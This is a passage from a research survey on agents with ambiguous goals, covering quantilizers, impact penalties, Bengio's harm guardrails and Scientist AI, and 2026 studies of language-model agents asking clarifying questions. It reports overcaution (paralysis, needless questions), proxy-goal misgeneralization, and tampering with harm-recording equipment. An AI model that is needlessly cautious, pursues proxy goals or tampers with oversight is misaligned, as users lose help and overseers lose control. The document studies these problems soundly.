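An agent can also limit how far it departs from what people are known to do or accept. Taylor and colleagues' 2016 agenda proposed "conservative concepts", which exclude unusual examples. A system that has learned what a screwdriver is from pictures might make a tiny one because it is cheap and still fits the definition. A conservative concept would cover only typical screwdrivers. In CoinRun, every typical success has a coin beside a wall, so such a concept might exclude both a bare wall and a coin in the middle of a level. The agent could then tell that neither was a clear success, but it would still have to choose what to do.

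A quantilizer limits the choice of action instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced this design by Jessica Taylor with the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, such as the plans that human traders might make. It ranks these by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the base probabilities. No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so for any kind of harm

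expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the base distribution

If one human plan in 10,000 would crash the market and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer crashes it at most once in 100 attempts. This limit holds even if the designers don't know what makes a plan harmful. But a smaller *q* raises the limit, and a larger one makes the agent little better than the people it imitates. If the agent chooses separately at each step, each choice at 1% raises the limit on harm 100-fold, so two steps raise it 10,000-fold.

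The same calculation applies to a proxy goal. Suppose people miss the coin in 5% of CoinRun levels, and a quantilizer picks from the 10% of their runs that move right fastest. It could miss the coin in up to half the levels, because the few runs that skip the coin may well be the fastest.

Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), penalizes an agent for changing what it could achieve later. Designers give the agent its main reward *R* and several auxiliary rewards. For each auxiliary reward *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could earn after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *a*₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. As Overman and Bayati (2026) describe it in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent maximizes

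*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)

For example, a robot could earn 10, 8 and 2 points on three auxiliary rewards if it did nothing. Pushing a box into a corner, where it would get stuck, changes these to 10, 3 and 2. Walking around the box changes them to 9.5, 8 and 2. If pushing earns a main reward of 1 and walking around earns 0.9, the totals are:

| λ | Push the box | Walk around it | Do nothing |
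|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 50 | −11.50 | −0.35 | 0 |

The robot pushes the box when there is no penalty, walks around it when λ is 1, and does nothing when λ is 50. The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble the intended goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even random auxiliary rewards made agents in grid worlds both cautious and effective. The penalty limits side effects but does not help an agent choose between goals. Running past a coin may barely change what a CoinRun agent could do later, so the penalty would do little to discourage it.

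### Blocking actions that might cause harm

A guardrail is a separate check that rejects an action if the predicted chance of harm is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain their version with a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the one member who correctly predicts harm. Acting on the most alarming prediction is safer, provided that the theory behind it is plausible enough. The guardrail works as follows:

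1. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data.
2. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It finds the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts for the action.
4. It rejects the action if this exceeds a set limit.

Suppose there are three theories and the limit is 5%:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm |
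|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.30 | 1% |
| C | 0.10 | 40% |

The average prediction is 4.4%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. If α is 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps all three theories and rejects the action because of theory C. If α is 0.2, it drops theory C and allows the action.

Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action. This holds even if the agent's situation keeps changing, but the true theory must be among those the guardrail considers.

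The guardrail was tested on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options. A hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no values determined the average reward for each option, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. The 1,024 possible patterns were equally likely at first, so by the formula a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely exploded but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent exploded often. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

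Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action, because risks add up over a run.

A guardrail with a small enough α can also keep two interpretations of harm, "harm has occurred" and "harm has been recorded", because the data fits both as long as the equipment that records harm works. If disabling or altering that equipment is harmful under the correct interpretation, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

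*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building such a guardrail from a "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system predicts the log-odds of harm with and without releasing an answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount. Designers describe the harm in ordinary language. If the description is ambiguous, the system is supposed to account for several readings, which makes it more likely to withhold an answer that would be harmful under one of them.

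The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides serious harm. Such a predictor would have to make coordinated errors across many questions, and training never rewards it for what happens as a result of its answers. The proof assumes that such predictors are rare at the start and that training does not make them much more common. The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, which are a central problem for ambiguous goals. Even a perfectly honest predictor would not warn that a CoinRun agent was about to miss the coin if nothing in the predictor's data suggested that the coin mattered.

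The project is now well funded. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the governments of Canada and Germany have given CAN$300 million to LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system. However, the main published progress is theoretical, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

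### Paralysis and unsafe defaults

The more possibilities an agent considers, the more likely it is that any given action looks terrible under one of them. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can then defer to its mentor, but an agent with no mentor doesn't have that option. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior. The mentor could do this before the agent is in use, so nobody would have to be available later. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that treats novelty as bad. Its mentor must know a safe action but doesn't have to recognize every catastrophe.

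Paralysis is tolerable only if doing nothing is safe, which many of these methods assume when they measure an action against inaction. Suppose a car is about to hit a wall. Braking would preserve all its options, while doing nothing would leave it able to achieve very little. Attainable utility preservation with "do nothing" as the baseline would count that difference as a large impact and penalize braking.

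A guardrail that measures risk relative to inaction has a different weakness. If stopping in a highway lane carries a 20% risk of harm and driving on carries 1%, the guardrail correctly lets the car drive on. But even if pulling over carries only a 0.1% risk, the guardrail can't evaluate that option unless another part of the system proposes it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes withholding an answer is the conservative option, and that an agent would need a separate safe default policy.

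Designers can let the default action depend on the situation, as Overman and Bayati do with a baseline action for each state. A car, for example, could stop in a parking lot but pull over on a highway. But the agent must then recognize which situation it is in, and this may be hardest when it most needs the default.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from grid worlds and other small simulations. Kang and colleagues used real photographs and text, but no sequences of actions. Overman and Bayati ran the most realistic test of an agent. They extended attainable utility preservation to use scores from several overseers and adjust λ automatically, and they kept violations close to chosen targets in coding tasks and text-based games. Their method raises λ after a violation and lowers it otherwise, so it controls how often harm occurs over time but can't prevent a first catastrophe. It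 also needs a signal that something has gone wrong, which a CoinRun agent would not have when it ran past the coin. The "prudent" ACE agent acted in CoinRun without an answer about its goal, but it missed the coin in about a third of the levels.

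## Training language models to ask for clarification

A language model's user is often available to answer a question, so the model needs a cautious default less than an unattended robot does. Yet models have tended to guess what an ambiguous request means. Wu, Galley and colleagues found in *CollabLLM* (2025) that GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous questions in a reading comprehension test. Part of the cause may be how developers train models on human preferences.

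### Why preference training can discourage questions

In standard preference training, annotators read a conversation and rank possible replies. A clarifying question is hard to judge at that point because its benefit comes later, when the model uses the user's answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that annotators therefore prefer a complete answer that assumes one interpretation. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) offers some support, reporting that models with preference training made fewer attempts to establish shared understanding, such as asking for clarification, than models with only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses.

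Suppose half the people who ask a question about "football" mean soccer and half mean American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies half of them. Asking which sport they mean satisfies nobody immediately, but it lets the model satisfy everyone with its next reply. Zhang and colleagues score a question by this later result:

1. Take questions for which annotators have given one or more correct answers, and simulate one user for each answer.
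2. Have each simulated user reply to the model's clarifying question.
3. Let the model answer, and score its question by the share of users who get the answer they expected.
4. Score direct answers in the same way, and prefer a direct answer if there is a tie.
5. Train the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

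They tested three small models on 1,960 search queries, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a model gives most of the expected answers and few others.

| Model's behavior and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, fine-tuned on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, also trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
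| Always asks, also trained on later results | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on later results helped all three models, while training on ratings of single replies had mixed effects. However, asking also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions, from 25.0 to 38.3. The simulated users had access to the expected answers, so their replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers discarded replies that stated the answer.

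Another version of the Llama 2 model, which could choose whether to ask, asked on 56% of the queries and scored 24.3. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same ask rate. A separate classifier agreed more often (59.0%), but using it to decide when to ask lowered the score to 23.9. The model had apparently learned something about when a question would help it answer, which is different from recognizing ambiguity.

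### Telling an unclear request from missing knowledge

A model may be uncertain because a request has several meanings or because it doesn't know the answer. Semantic entropy can be high in both cases, but a question to the user is likely to help only in the first. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two by having a model answer several clarified versions of the request. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify the United States and another France. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

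total entropy = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy under each clarification

Suppose all the possible answers are equally likely:

| Situation | Total entropy | Disagreement | Average entropy | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clarifications, each with a different certain answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | Ask the user |
| A clear question, with the model torn between two answers | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Look up the answer |
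| Two clarifications, each with two possible answers of its own | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | Ask, then look up the answer |

Hou and colleagues estimate a language model's uncertainty by varying the clarifications added to its input, whereas deep ensembles keep the input fixed and vary the network. They call the disagreement between the model's outputs aleatoric because further training would not remove it, although an answer from the user would. They first tried varying the examples in ChatGPT's prompt, but the estimates barely differed between ambiguous and clear questions. They report that varying the clarifications gave accurate estimates on several language tasks.

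The method depends on generating the right clarifications. In the CoinRun level with two coins, the clarifications "the red coin" and "the blue coin" would lead to different actions, so the agent would ask. But an agent that had learned to run right regardless of its instructions would run right under both clarifications, so it would not ask.

### Training on ambiguity that the model perceives

How ambiguous a question seems depends on what the reader knows. A model that knows of national championships in both tennis and golf can recognize that "the national championship" is unclear, but a model that knows of only one may not. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, use this in a method called Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity:

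1. The model responds to each training question, and the researchers set aside those it handles correctly.
2. The model rewrites each remaining question to be more specific. For example, it changes a question about how many pages *Brave New World* has into one about the 1932 edition.
3. The researchers calculate the model's average entropy over the words of each version. If it falls by more than a set threshold, they treat the original question as ambiguous, whatever its human label.
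4. They pair each ambiguous question with a request for clarification, add an equal number of questions the model already handled correctly, and fine-tune the model on both.

This method selected 3,088 training examples for a small Llama 2 model. On all five test sets, the resulting model's F1 score for detecting ambiguity was 1.7 to 5 points higher than that of a model trained on the full set of 10,036 human-labeled examples. It was also less likely than models trained in other ways to ask needless questions where it had previously answered correctly.

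The method doesn't help if the model is unaware of the meaning the user has in mind.

### Learning from whole conversations

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a model to ask about personal preferences, such as a user's diet when the user wants a pasta recipe. They combined everyday tasks with fictional people to make 25,500 cases, most of them for training. Each round of training works as follows:

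1. GPT-4 reads a description of the person and writes an ideal response to the task.
2. The model in training, which can't see the description, has ten short conversations with another model that plays the person.
3. The researchers keep the conversation that makes the ideal response most probable according to the original model.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the questions in these conversations and on the responses that the current model gives after them.

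After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on 72% of test tasks. The share fell to 65% or less when weaker models simulated the user.

The model had to learn both to ask and to use the answers. When the team trained it only on questions, it lost the ability to respond and performed worse than the original. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal responses, it apparently learned to invent details the person had not mentioned. Giving the original model the better conversations raised its win rate to only 57%, and the advantage disappeared after another round. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise finds that the remaining bottleneck in multi-turn conversations is answering correctly after a clarification.

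Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, developed action-based contrastive self-training for cases where developers have few example conversations. Each turn in the data has a label, "clarify" or "answer". The algorithm starts with pairs of responses, in which the preferred response takes the labeled action and the rejected one takes the other. It then updates the pairs as the model learns:

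1. The model writes its own response to a turn.
2. If the response takes the wrong action, it becomes the rejected response.
3. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer.
4. If the answer is good enough, the whole conversation becomes the preferred example. Otherwise it becomes the rejected one.
5. The algorithm applies DPO to the updated pair.

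The team tested this on questions about financial reports. With 50 training examples, the model's answers after a clarification scored 57.2 out of 100, compared with 43.5 for supervised fine-tuning and 35.6 for DPO with fixed pairs. With 250 examples, the scores were much closer, at 62.0, 56.7 and 57.4, respectively.

CollabLLM, the method by Wu and colleagues, requires no labels for when to ask. It simulates several ways a conversation might continue after a reply, and rewards the reply with the average of

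task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

Tokens are the words and word pieces in the conversation, λ sets the penalty for length, and another language model scores interactivity. In one example, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. The original model wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words without being asked, while the CollabLLM model first asked about the user's preferences. A reward for the helpfulness of the immediate reply was higher for the code with the unrequested additions, but the CollabLLM reward was higher for the questions. This fits the explanation by Zhang and colleagues, although it is only one case.

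Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Compared with the original model, the CollabLLM model increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well. People took longer than they did with the uninstructed model, and one complained that it asked the same questions "over and over".

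### Reinforcement learning for agents that use tools

An agent that uses tools can also learn from a failed action that it lacks information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* adds a small language model, called a clarifier, to customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The clarifier reads the result of each tool call, such as an order lookup, and decides whether to ask the user a question. Its reward is

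average log P(goal | context, question, answer) − average log P(goal | context)

where the averages are over the tokens in a description of the user's true goal. Staying silent earns zero, so the clarifier gains only from answers that make the true goal more probable. The simulated user gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. With a more helpful user, the clarifier could have earned rewards for vague ones.

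| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Clarifier turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The clarifier trained on a judge's ratings did well on shop tasks, which were in its training data, but reduced success on airline tasks from 14.3% to 8%. Questions that a judge rates highly are apparently not always useful. The information-gain reward improved results only slightly, equivalent to about two more completed tasks out of 115 for the shop and one or two out of 50 for the airline. Across five agents, the average improvement was 3.7%.

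*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to question a simulated user before starting a programming task. The training favored questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. The model succeeded about as often as GPT-5 (36.8%) while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't improve results, and some questions made them worse by adding irrelevant information.

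### Needless questions as goal misgeneralization

A reward can also specify what the model should ask about. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed details from exam questions and listed what was missing. During the conversation, their model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that covered none of the missing details. It gained 0.8 for covering some of them and 1 for covering all. The training improved accuracy, including in new subject areas. But if every training request lacks something, the proxy goal "always ask first" earns as much reward as "ask when something is missing", just as "run right" earned as much as "get the coin" in CoinRun.

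Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations in which a computer asked for the unknown values in an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 and then evaluated it. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, even though the prompt had told it to provide the result once it knew all the values. The model had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

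Gopher learned to ask needless questions from a prompt, without any change to its weights, and newer models would probably avoid this obvious mistake. A few examples with no unknowns might also have prevented it, just as a few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. But later training methods have also increased needless questions. The table shows how often two small models asked for clarification, by question, before and after training.

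| Model and test | Ask rate on ambiguous questions | Ask rate on clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, reading comprehension, before CollabLLM | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| The same, after CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5, financial reports, before CIGAsk | 0% | 0% |
| The same, after CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The CollabLLM model had trained on programming help, so this kind of task was new to it. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present CIGAsk, a reinforcement learning method that penalizes needless questions directly. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question immediately has no effect on this part of the reward. Another part rewards each clarifying question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct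 answer. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probabilities to keep this measure stable.

Training with CIGAsk raised the overall answer score from 0.581 to 0.795. It also made the model much more selective than a prompted version, which asked for clarification on about 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. But only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of every 100 questions, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. About 60% of its requests would therefore be unnecessary, and real users, unlike a simulated one, might tire of them.

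Training can improve a model's questions without teaching it when to ask them. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), trained models asked more useful questions, but when they could decide how many to ask, they asked too few compared with a baseline that used a fixed number. Training with impatient simulated users did not clearly make the models better at dealing with such users.

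### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish descriptions of how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an online commentary, also lists a guideline to state assumptions.

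These rules suggest that an assistant may choose folder names itself if it tells the user, but should ask before deleting anything. If nobody answers, it should presumably leave the files alone. The word "appropriate" doesn't specify how much uncertainty justifies a question, which value-of-information calculations try to determine.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic wants the model, Claude, to understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself, and to find the best action where existing rules might fail. This could help with ambiguous requests that no rule covers, but the result depends on how the judgment Claude learned in training generalizes.

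Written rules have a similar limitation, because a model must learn to apply them. The same training might teach a model to ask when a wrong assumption could do harm, or to ask when a request resembles the ambiguous ones in training. A model that learned the second rule would ask about a harmless request that resembles those examples, and would fail to ask about a risky one that does not.

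## When language-model agents ask, and what it gains them

A language-model agent can get a detail wrong early in a long task and build on the mistake for dozens of steps. In 2026, several research groups measured how often such agents ask for missing details and how much the answers help. They started from tasks whose full requirements they knew, so they could withhold some of them and check whether the agent recovered them.

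### Removing information from long tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, published a method in February that turns a fully specified task into one with a known gap:

1. A language model splits the instructions into pieces and labels each one as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. It also estimates how much the task depends on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it.
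2. The method deletes one or two pieces, using these estimates to choose them.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times without being able to ask. If they always fail, the missing information is "outcome-critical". If they always succeed, the gap is "benign".
4. A language model checks for deletions that merely create a different task. For example, removing the age limits from a request for users aged 18 to 34 leaves a valid request for all users.

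The team made 285 such tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover tool use, office work in a simulated company, and code repair. It gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The table shows results for 100 tool-use tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Model | Ask rate, by run | Solved without asking | Solved with the asking tool | Percentage points gained per 100 questions |
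|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 15 |

With full instructions, the same models solved 87–100% of the tasks, so asking recovered much of the loss but not all of it. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every run but gained no more than Sonnet 4.5, which asked far fewer questions. On code repair, however, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

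A high gain per question does not show that a model asks often enough. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, but it asked in only 18% of runs and improved by just 4.8 percentage points.

The benefit also depended on what was missing. Without asking, Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the tool-use tasks that were missing context, and the tool for asking questions did not improve that result. When a constraint was missing, the tool raised its success rate from 37% to 78%.

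Pu and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 how available the user was. It asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to answer them, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. Its improvement in partial credit fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. The model kept about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions, which suggests that it mostly dropped the less useful ones, as a value-of-information rule would.

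As in CoinRun, it would take a comparison with random asking to show whether these gains came from recognizing the gaps.

### When an answer stops helping

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues studied the timing of answers separately from an agent's ability to notice that information is missing. On 84 of the LHAW tasks, they disabled the asking tool and inserted the missing information themselves at set points in the run. They set these points relative to the average number of actions the model needed with full instructions. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded.

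| Missing information | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | Answer at 30% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 70% | Answer at 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

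On tool-use tasks, learning the goal early restored nearly all the lost performance, but learning it after the midpoint restored none. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent that starts with the wrong tools soon uses up much of its run. The figures for missing goals come from only 18 model-task pairs, so the fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of five pairs.

Gulati and colleagues' detailed results mostly do not support the claim in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint of a task is worse than never asking. On tool-use tasks, agents that got late answers generally did about as well as they would have without one. They did clearly worse only when missing inputs were supplied 90% of the way through. On code repair, even answers at 90% raised success by 12 to 25 points. The office tasks were too hard to show a clear pattern.

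The team also ran 300 office sessions in which the agents could choose to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through a session for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. This would be too late to ask about a missing goal if office tasks resemble the tool-use tasks.

Ask rates can vary greatly between experiments. On tasks from the same office benchmark, Pu and colleagues had found that these three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs. The two studies selected different tasks, but the gap is still a reason not to treat an ask rate as a fixed trait of a model.

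Later evidence also favors early questions. In *SWE-Clar* (October 2026), a benchmark, agents build new software for a client whose requirements are incomplete. *SWE-Clar* compared agents that finished asking before they began to code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. For one of the two models tested, 30 tasks succeeded only when all the questions came first, and seven succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. For the other model, the counts were 29 and three.

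### The software around the model

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) varied both the model and the harness, the software that gives a language model its tools and manages the information it receives. The benchmark adapts 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran each of five models, from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 families, in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

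Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the team estimated what answers would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked, they replaced that run's result with the average for the same model, harness and task when the instructions were complete. This assumes that an answer would have supplied all the missing information, so the estimates are probably optimistic.

| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, estimated with answers |
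|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal did more damage than an ambiguous one when agents got no answers, but was estimated to do less when they got answers, because agents asked more useful questions when the goal was missing. This fits what Pu and colleagues observed when they replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them. Agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about the vague phrases, whereas a complete gap may be easier to notice.

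Missing constraints are the hardest case for an agent that relies on asking. When the instructions left out a rule, the agents completed the task as often as when the instructions were complete, but they almost always broke that rule. They met no obstacle that might have prompted a question. Some of the rules may have been impossible to guess, so breaking them doesn't necessarily reflect poor judgment. Still, the results show that smooth progress is weak evidence that an agent has understood its task.

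How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% of runs with the other three. Most of the variation comes from this one harness, but the result suggests that developers can change how often a model asks without retraining it.

### Questions about facts that matter

A better test of judgment is whether agents ask about the facts that affect their decisions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a benchmark for this with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent receives a short request and incomplete or outdated records, and a simulated operator has the missing facts.

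An optimization program calculates how much each fact matters. A plan's loss is 0 if the plan is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. If *x* is a plan, the regret from not knowing a fact is

Δ = minₓ max(loss of *x* if the fact is false, loss of *x* if the fact is true)

Regret is how much the safest plan loses in its worse case, compared with the best plan for that case. It is zero when the same plan is best either way, even if the unknown fact changes how well that plan does. In one task, a factory blends ingredients for candy. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret is zero. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is useful to ask about it.

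The benchmark pairs many of the useful facts with "twins", which sound equally important but don't affect the best plan. For example, one vehicle's earlier return time changes the best routes, but another's doesn't. An agent that asked indiscriminately would learn both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Final plan infeasible | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
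|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every fact in advance, only 5–28% of their first plans were infeasible, so most failures came from missing information. The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the twins. This small difference in favor of useful facts is uncertain, because each model attempted each task only once and the margins of error overlap.

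The preference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins. The models may do better with real colleagues in one respect, because the operator answered only questions about specific objects, while a person might well answer "any other constraints?" with the most important one.

The agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which hid differences in how well they had asked questions. Three models began with infeasible plans on 58%, 79% and 81% of tasks but finished within two percentage points of each other. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend judging an agent's questions by its first plan, before any feedback.

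Asking also can't fix errors in carrying out a request. In October, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. A language model rephrased each request as one of 44 fictional people, such as a retired person with little technical knowledge, and answered the agent's questions in character. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441.

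The agents asked 609 questions, about one for every five runs, and only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask before acting didn't help with the rephrased requests; its completion score went from 0.434 to 0.421. Of the runs that lost points, 59.9% were ones in which the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong, and 17.1% lost points only because of unstated requirements.

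In another 11.2% of these runs, the agent stopped because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review the work, and the automatic check counted this as failure. Training agents on such scores would discourage them from deferring even when a user had asked them to.

### What simulated users hide

Ask2Decide also shows how a simulated user can distort results. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. Often they said only that the plan was wrong. When a language model with ordinary instructions played the operator, it omitted the fact in 7% of such replies.

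A helpful rejection lets an agent repair its plan without having asked a good question, but the effect on the final results was small in this experiment. The share of first plans that were infeasible was 32.9% with people and 48.5% with the simulated operator. For final plans, it was 7.6% with people and 6.1% with the simulated operator. For the main comparison of models, Tang and colleagues used a simulated operator calibrated on the human sessions, which omitted the correcting fact 48% of the time.

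Other studies found similar problems in tests that pair an agent with a simulated customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reported that simulated users included polite expressions in 39% of their turns, about twice the rate of real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7.

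User simulators are improving. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) describes one trained to imitate real users. Agents' success rates with it differed from their rates with people by 0.069 on average, compared with 0.188 when GPT-5.5 played the user. But *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (November 2026) found that real users push back more when an assistant challenges their views, while the main GPT-based simulator changed its behavior far less.

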